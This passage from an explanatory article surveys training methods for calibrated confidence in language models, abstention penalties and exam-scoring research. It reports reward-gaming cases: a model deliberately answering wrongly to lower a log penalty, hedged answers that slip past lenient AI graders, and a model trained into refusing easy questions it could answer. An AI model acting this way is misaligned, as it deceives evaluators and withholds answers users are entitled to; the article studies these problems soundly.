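Most of this gap comes from the reward rather than the prompts, with a smaller contribution from the written analysis. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it received RLCR's longer prompt. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

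On mathematics, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers were better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR's uncertainty analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of a solution.

To improve these analyses, Damani and colleagues added a supervised warm-up before RLCR. They took 500 of the untrained model's solutions, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and trained the model to imitate the result. This raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08. But accuracy on non-mathematical datasets fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

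Most of this loss in accuracy came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training, although it first looked like forgetting. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. When they added an instruction not to do this on non-mathematical questions, accuracy recovered to 49.8%, but ECE on those datasets rose from 0.18 to 0.21.

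### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, so a bad confidence report also affects the solution before it. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly but states 10% confidence. The reward is 1 − (1 − 0.10)² = 0.19. If the group's average reward is 0.40, training makes the whole response less likely, including the correct solution.

Pavlenko and colleagues divide the response into two blocks. The first, the solution, gets an advantage based only on correctness. The second, the analysis and stated confidence, gets one based only on the Brier score. For the second block, they compare each response only with others that had the same outcome, because comparing a confidence report after a correct answer with one after a wrong answer would be unfair.

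For example, suppose that two correct answers come with confidences of 60% and 80%, and so do two wrong ones.

| Outcome | Stated confidence | Negative Brier score | Average for that outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Correct | 80% | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Wrong | 60% | −0.36 | −0.50 | +0.14 |
| Wrong | 80% | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

Training then raises confidence after correct answers and lowers it after wrong ones. The adjustment is larger after wrong answers here because 60% and 80% are both further from 0 than from 1.

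The results were close to RLCR's. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.032, compared with 75.0% and 0.043 for RLCR. Its ECE was worse on harder competition problems, at 0.126 compared with RLCR's 0.092. A 3-billion-parameter model had half RLCR's ECE on MATH-500 but slightly lower accuracy.

Separate credit helps more clearly by making the log score usable. The log penalty no longer affects the solution, so the model can't reduce it by learning to answer wrongly on purpose. With the log score in the confidence block, accuracy on MATH-500 was 69.7% after 512 training steps and 76.7% after 1,024. The Brier version reached 75.1% in 512 steps, so the model learned more slowly with the log score, and its higher final accuracy may be due only to the longer training.

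*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also separates the two signals, using a mask that keeps the correctness update away from the confidence tokens and the calibration update away from the reasoning. In both methods, the same weights still produce the solution and the confidence, so an update aimed at one can change the other. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by having the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as after the answer.

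A separate verifier avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers because it rates solutions it didn't choose. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. They used a log score because they found that squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes. Both scores are strictly proper, so the best rating is the same under either, and the difference must come from how training proceeds.

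Their reward converts the ratings to probabilities between 10% and 90% before scoring them, so the best rating for a solution with a 30% chance of being correct is 2.5 instead of 3, and the best rating for any solution with a chance of 90% or more is 10. The ratings would be somewhat too extreme if a user read them directly as probabilities.

### Confidence in several answers

RLCR trains the model to state confidence in one answer at a time, and these statements can contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the confidence given to different answers, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on other datasets, as would happen if a model gave one date 70% and another 60%.

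Puri and colleagues train the model to list several answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score across all the answers. If only one answer can be right, a format rule also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. With three answers, each correct one adds a full point while each Brier score is divided by three, so replacing an unlikely answer with a likelier one always raises the expected reward.

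On DDXPlus, the medical dataset, the model listed three possible diagnoses. An average of 0.77 were correct, compared with 0.65 across three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first choice was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. On the version of HotpotQA with missing evidence, the average number of correct answers rose from 0.22 to 0.27, and the accuracy of the first choice rose from 17% to 19%. Whether the first choice becomes less accurate therefore seems to depend on the task.

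When the possible answers form a fixed list, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. The model that routes court documents, for example, outputs a probability for every option, so its developer can apply a proper scoring rule to those probabilities directly. Antunes and colleagues point out that training this way has the same optimum as the equivalent reinforcement learning reward, without the noise from sampling. A chatbot that writes its answer and confidence as text doesn't have a fixed list of answers.

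### Good calibration with little separation

A constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated, as in the earlier ten-question example, but it doesn't always earn the highest RLCR reward. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half of a set and a 30% chance on each question in the other half. If it states 60% every time, it earns an average reward of 0.36. If it tells the two kinds apart and states 90% for one and 30% for the other, it earns an average of 0.45.

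The difference of 0.09 is the variance of p across the questions. So RLCR rewards the model for stating higher confidence when p is higher, but only a little when p varies little. If the model can't detect which questions have higher p, it scores best by stating its average accuracy.

Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA runs show how much this matters. The last column gives the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy would get if it always stated that accuracy as its confidence.

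| Model after RLCR | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B had a better Brier score than it would have had by reporting the same confidence every time. Its reports varied widely, with many between 40% and 80%, and were informative about individual answers. OLMo-2's ECE fell from 0.38 under the right-or-wrong reward to 0.09 under RLCR, but its Brier score was no better than always reporting 61% would have given. Qwen3-8B did worse than a constant report, although RLCR still improved on the Brier score of 0.36 it had under the right-or-wrong reward.

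Two later methods aim at separation more directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) proposes RLSR, whose reward depends only on how a response's confidence ranks among the others. Tied responses share the average weight, so a model gains nothing by stating the same number every time. But because the reward ignores the numbers themselves, a model could state 3% for every correct answer and 2% for every wrong one and still rank them perfectly. RLSR also didn't beat RLCR everywhere. When both methods measured confidence by the probability of the model's words, RLSR did worse on two measures of performance on unfamiliar data.

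*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. Suppose ten answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. A user who tolerates no errors can accept the first four. A user who tolerates 20% can accept the first six, one of which is wrong.

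The method, called CARE, estimates these cut-offs across many questions and rewards the model when its confidence falls on the correct side of them. The wrong answer in fifth place earns a positive reward under the strict cut-off, which excludes it, and a negative one under the lenient cut-off, which includes it. To improve its reward, the model has to give wrong answers lower confidence than right answers to other questions, which it can't do by stating the same confidence every time.

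### When the confidence is low

RLCR lowers the confidence a model states for a hopeless guess but doesn't stop the model from guessing. A guess at an unknown birthday, with an honestly stated confidence of 1/365, earns (1/365)² on average, or about 0.0000075. "I don't know" with 0% confidence earns 0 if the checker marks it wrong, so guessing still has a tiny advantage. This does little harm if the user sees "30 September, 0.3% confidence", but if the application displays only the answer, the user sees the same unsupported date as before.

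Someone therefore has to decide how to use q. A developer can hide answers below 75%, for example, but the stated confidence has an average error of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks, so the answers that pass the cut-off could be right much less often than 75% of the time. A person may also ignore the number, and a program that reads only the answer field will never use it. Damani and colleagues tested stated confidence with calibration measures and voting rules, which always use the number, so their results don't show how much it would help human readers.

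*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* presents RLEC as a way to avoid this problem, because the model itself abstains when it can't meet the threshold in the prompt. RLEC's calibration was comparable to RLCR's in a 4-billion-parameter model, and its rate of overconfidence was lower in a 30-billion-parameter model. But an abstention withholds an answer that might have been a useful lead. An RLCR model also keeps attempting hard questions, whereas Damani and colleagues note that a model that has learned to abstain on them may stop trying, and then it can't learn to solve them.

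For longer responses, Wu and colleagues suggest showing the full text and highlighting the claims the model is unsure of. Deleting a doubtful step from a mathematical solution would make the rest hard to follow, while highlighting it shows the reader where to check. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained the model's confidence in each step using only whether the final answer was correct. On the same logarithmic measure as before, their small model gained 0.183 from flagging individual claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.019.

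## The case for right-or-wrong scoring

Some people would rather have a guess than "I don't know", because they can check the guess before relying on it. If it is wrong, they lose only the time it takes to reject it, so a score that doesn't penalize wrong answers comes close to measuring what they want.

### When a 10% guess is worth having

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. A working patch would save her 60 minutes, while a faulty patch that she installs without noticing the fault would waste 180. If the model replies that it can't fix the bug, she neither gains nor loses time. Instead it writes a patch that has a 10% chance of being correct.

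If she installs the patch unchecked, her average gain is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 180 = −156 minutes. If she first runs tests that take 2 minutes and catch every fault, her average gain is 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4 minutes.

| What she does with the patch | Average gain at p = 10% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Installs it unchecked | −156 minutes | 75% |
| Reads it for 20 minutes and catches any fault | −14 minutes | 33% |
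| Runs 2-minute tests that catch any fault | +4 minutes | 3.3% |
| Runs 2-minute tests that miss one faulty patch in five | −28 minutes | 40% |

If a reliable check takes K units of effort and a correct answer is worth V units of effort, a guess is worth having when its probability p of being correct is above K/V. As checking takes less effort, this threshold approaches 0, which is the threshold under right-or-wrong scoring. Such scoring therefore suits a user who can check answers without effort or error.

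The checks have to catch nearly all errors. At p = 10%, the patch stops being worth testing once the tests miss more than about 2.5% of faulty patches. A program that verifies formal proofs can meet that standard, but many software test suites probably can't.

Quick checks also make repeated attempts worthwhile. If each new patch has an independent 10% chance of working and the programmer tests up to ten, stopping at the first success, she has a 65% chance of a fix and gains 26 minutes on average. But one model's attempts are rarely independent. Suppose every attempt succeeds on one bug in ten and fails on the other nine. Ten attempts are then no more likely to produce a fix than one, and she loses 12 minutes on average. Right-or-wrong training can make attempts even less independent, because it favours giving the most likely answer every time.

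Guesses are useful for patches and proofs because testing a patch or proof is much easier than finding one. An easy check doesn't make a guess useful if the check also reveals the answer. Someone who verifies a guessed birthday by looking it up learns the date from the record, so the guess saved no work.

The value of abstaining also depends on what happens afterward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and trigger a fallback, such as handing over the task. The reward for stopping depends on how useful that fallback is. If the programmer could pass the bug to a colleague whose fix would save her 30 minutes, a working patch from the model would save her only 30 minutes more than that. The lowest p at which the patch is worth testing would then double to 6.7%.

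This is a good argument for guessing but a weaker one for ignoring confidence. The programmer benefits from a patch with a 10% chance of working only if she knows to test it. If the model also stated its confidence, she could test the patches most likely to work first and skip those with less than a 3.3% chance.

### Attempts at hard problems during training

A model can't learn a solution that it never samples. Suppose it solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct one for the reward to reinforce. If the model abstains nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 1.6%. With a penalty of one point per error, an attempt at this problem earns −0.96 on average, so training pushes the model towards abstaining before it has had much opportunity to learn the solution.

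*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* reports that a penalty can also make a model refuse questions it can already answer. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy and hard factual questions, mixed so that answering everything would lose points on average. The first token of each response determined whether the model answered or refused.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in each of the three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

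The model had learned to refuse in general because the same weights influenced its decision on every question. In control runs where the hard questions no longer affected the reward, it kept answering the easy ones. Once a model refuses nearly everything, it recovers slowly because the gradient towards answering is close to 0. The usual KL penalty can't fix this, since its gradient towards the reference model shrinks in the same way. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

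A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering most of the easy questions again.

It is unclear how often this collapse happens in ordinary training. Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward produced many abstentions but no collapse. The paper on the collapse gives two possible reasons. One is that GRPO distorts larger penalties but not the one-point penalty that Wei and colleagues used. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper also estimates that most frontier models would start to drift towards collapse at that penalty. The other is that answering every question may not have lost points on Wei and colleagues' training data. This is doubtful, because their Llama model initially got more test questions wrong than right, even with documents. Another possible reason is that their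 models could refuse in free text, which the collapse experiments didn't test.

The proposed remedy requires the model to answer every training question. It rewards correct answers but, unlike right-or-wrong scoring alone, also uses a proper scoring rule to train the model's confidence reports. The developer hides low-confidence answers only after training. In three runs with the small model, the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a linear probe on the model's internal activations, so confidence stated in words might not work as well.

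There is a strong case for making a model attempt hard problems during training, but a developer can do that and also score the model's confidence. One drawback of the RLCR reward is that it gives little extra credit for early progress on problems the model usually fails.

### Who sets the threshold

A quiz team and a journalist writing an obituary might both ask a model for the same person's birthday. The quiz team loses nothing by giving a wrong answer, so it wants the model's best guess. The journalist can leave the date out, and a wrong date might do nine times as much harm as the right one does good, so the model should give a date only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If both type the same question, the model has no information about which of them is asking.

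Any single penalty therefore suits some users and not others. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for setting the threshold for answering at 50% on every question. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on p, the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The reward is the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up, or (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. But an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better only when p is below 50%. The proposed reward varies with how hard a question is, but the quiz team and the journalist differ in how much an error harms them.

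Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because users rarely state a threshold. They also suggest that closed rubrics with penalties chosen to fit each question could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. They expect such penalties to be hard to set.

Right-or-wrong scoring still involves this judgement, because it sets the threshold at 0, which suits the quiz team but not the journalist. OpenAI says that errors are worse than abstentions. People who agree should want a threshold above 0 for answers that people will use unchecked, even if they differ on the number.

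A cautious default is also more practical. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when the prompt told it to guess, so a quiz team that wants a guess could easily get one. Requests for caution work less well, since all four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment still answered too often at the higher thresholds.

### Comparable scores and hedged answers

Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, while a penalty for wrong answers gives whoever runs the benchmark some control over which model wins. Even a small penalty reverses the order of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, so two leaderboards with different penalties could rank them in opposite orders.

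Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, instead of accuracy alone, would solve most of this problem, because readers could then apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

Penalties also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a language model is grading, and the model being tested answers, "I'm not certain, but possibly 30 September." A lenient grader might mark this correct if the date is right and treat it as an abstention, worth 0, if the date is wrong. If the date has a 10% chance of being right and a wrong answer loses 3 points, a plain answer scores −2.6 on average, but the hedged one scores +0.1. The hedge avoids the penalty, so the model should guess every time. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both answers average 0.1, so hedging doesn't help.

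This is an advantage of the simpler score when the grader reads free text. A benchmark can close the loophole by requiring the model to enter an answer or an abstention in a fixed field. For a similar reason, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* limits its claims about confidence rewards to cases where a program does the grading.

### Research on exam penalties

For decades, exam researchers have studied whether to penalize wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the standard penalty, which deducts 1/(C − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with C options. This makes a blind guess worth zero on average. With five options, a candidate who can rule out one gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing among the rest.

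Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that under this penalty a candidate who wants the highest expected score never gains by skipping a question. Many candidates have other aims or misjudge their chances, and instructions that serve them well are very hard to write. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore recommend counting only right answers, because that score depends less on candidates' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, treat the penalty as an example of irrationality among professional test-makers.

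Experiments support the worry about candidates. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people 20 history questions from practice tests for the SAT subject exams. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but with a quarter-point penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women skipped 2.84. When they later had to answer every question, men and women did equally well and were equally confident. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored lower. According to Baldiga (2014), the published version, differences in attitudes to risk explain less than half of the gap between men and women.

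Giving points for blank answers can have the same effect. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which half of the questions gave a point for a blank. Female participants left more of those questions blank than male participants, which lowered their scores. But *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found the reverse pattern on literature tests, where the gender gap in self-rated ability was also reversed.

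The case against penalties isn't settled, even for exams. Frary concludes that studies have generally found only small benefits or harms from them. *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) describes an assumption under which the penalty is clearly superior. According to Frary's summary of Lord's later work, the penalty measures ability better if candidates would otherwise have guessed at random on the questions they skip. The evidence on whether they would is mixed, and in some studies people did better than chance on questions they had skipped.

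*Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* estimates from simulations that counting only right answers is efficient on tests with more than about 80 questions. On shorter tests, luck influences the result too much.

The SAT, the American college admissions test, dropped its quarter-point penalty for wrong answers in 2016. Inside Higher Ed described the "strategy games" students had played to decide whether they had ruled out enough options to guess. The College Board (2014), which runs the test, called the new scoring a "simpler, more transparent model" when it announced the change.

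### What carries over to language models

The biggest difference between a student's exam answers and a model's answers is that people act only on the model's, so they need to know how willing the model is to guess. In an exam, willingness to guess only distorts the measurement of knowledge. A penalty for wrong answers can therefore be informative about a model even though it is unfair to a cautious student.

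The exam formula also has a different purpose, which is to cancel the expected gain from a blind guess. A birthday question has 365 possible answers, so the formula would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong one, and this would do almost nothing to discourage false answers. The penalties proposed for language models are much larger because they are meant to represent the harm from false answers.

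Timidity isn't a good explanation for every abstention by a model either. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA were right, so they would have lost points even under the old SAT penalty, where 20% of guesses must be right to break even.

*Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* found that the wording of a rule also affected how sure people thought they needed to be before answering. In a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues, models performed similarly with credits for abstaining and with equivalent penalties.

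Budescu and Bar-Hillel's point about poor judgement also applies to language models. Models misjudge their chances of being right, so a penalised score combines what a model knows with how well it decides when to answer. A developer who wants to measure knowledge alone has good reason to tell the model to answer everything and then count the right answers. Luck in guessing also matters less than in the simulations, because SimpleQA has thousands of questions rather than 80.

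### Whether users want answers

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects on commercial grounds in a 2025 essay for The Conversation, which Live Science republished as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argues that abstaining below a confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but spoil the user experience. According to a summary in Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, he thinks users could soon give up on ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time.

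This is plausible, but it is a prediction about users, not a measurement of their preferences. The abstention rate also depends heavily on what people ask. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions in SimpleQA, which were chosen to be difficult, and it should abstain far less often on everyday requests.

A good test would randomly assign users to versions of one model with different thresholds, then record how many kept using it and how many later discovered errors. Asking people which reply they prefer would be less informative, because an invented date looks as helpful as a real one until someone checks it.

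Xing's objection also applies mainly to refusals. A chatbot that replies "probably 30 September, but I'm not sure" still gives the user an answer. If users do abandon cautious chatbots, that would explain why companies keep rewarding guesses, but it wouldn't make the guesses more reliable.

Xing adds that a model needs more computation to decide whether it is certain enough to answer. How much more depends on the method. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, which could roughly triple the computation for each question. Stating a confidence takes only a few more words, and Damani and colleagues' model remained fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA even when it skipped its written analysis. OpenAI argues that being calibrated can take much less computation than being accurate. Its example is a small model that knows no Māori, which can say so when asked a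 question in that language.
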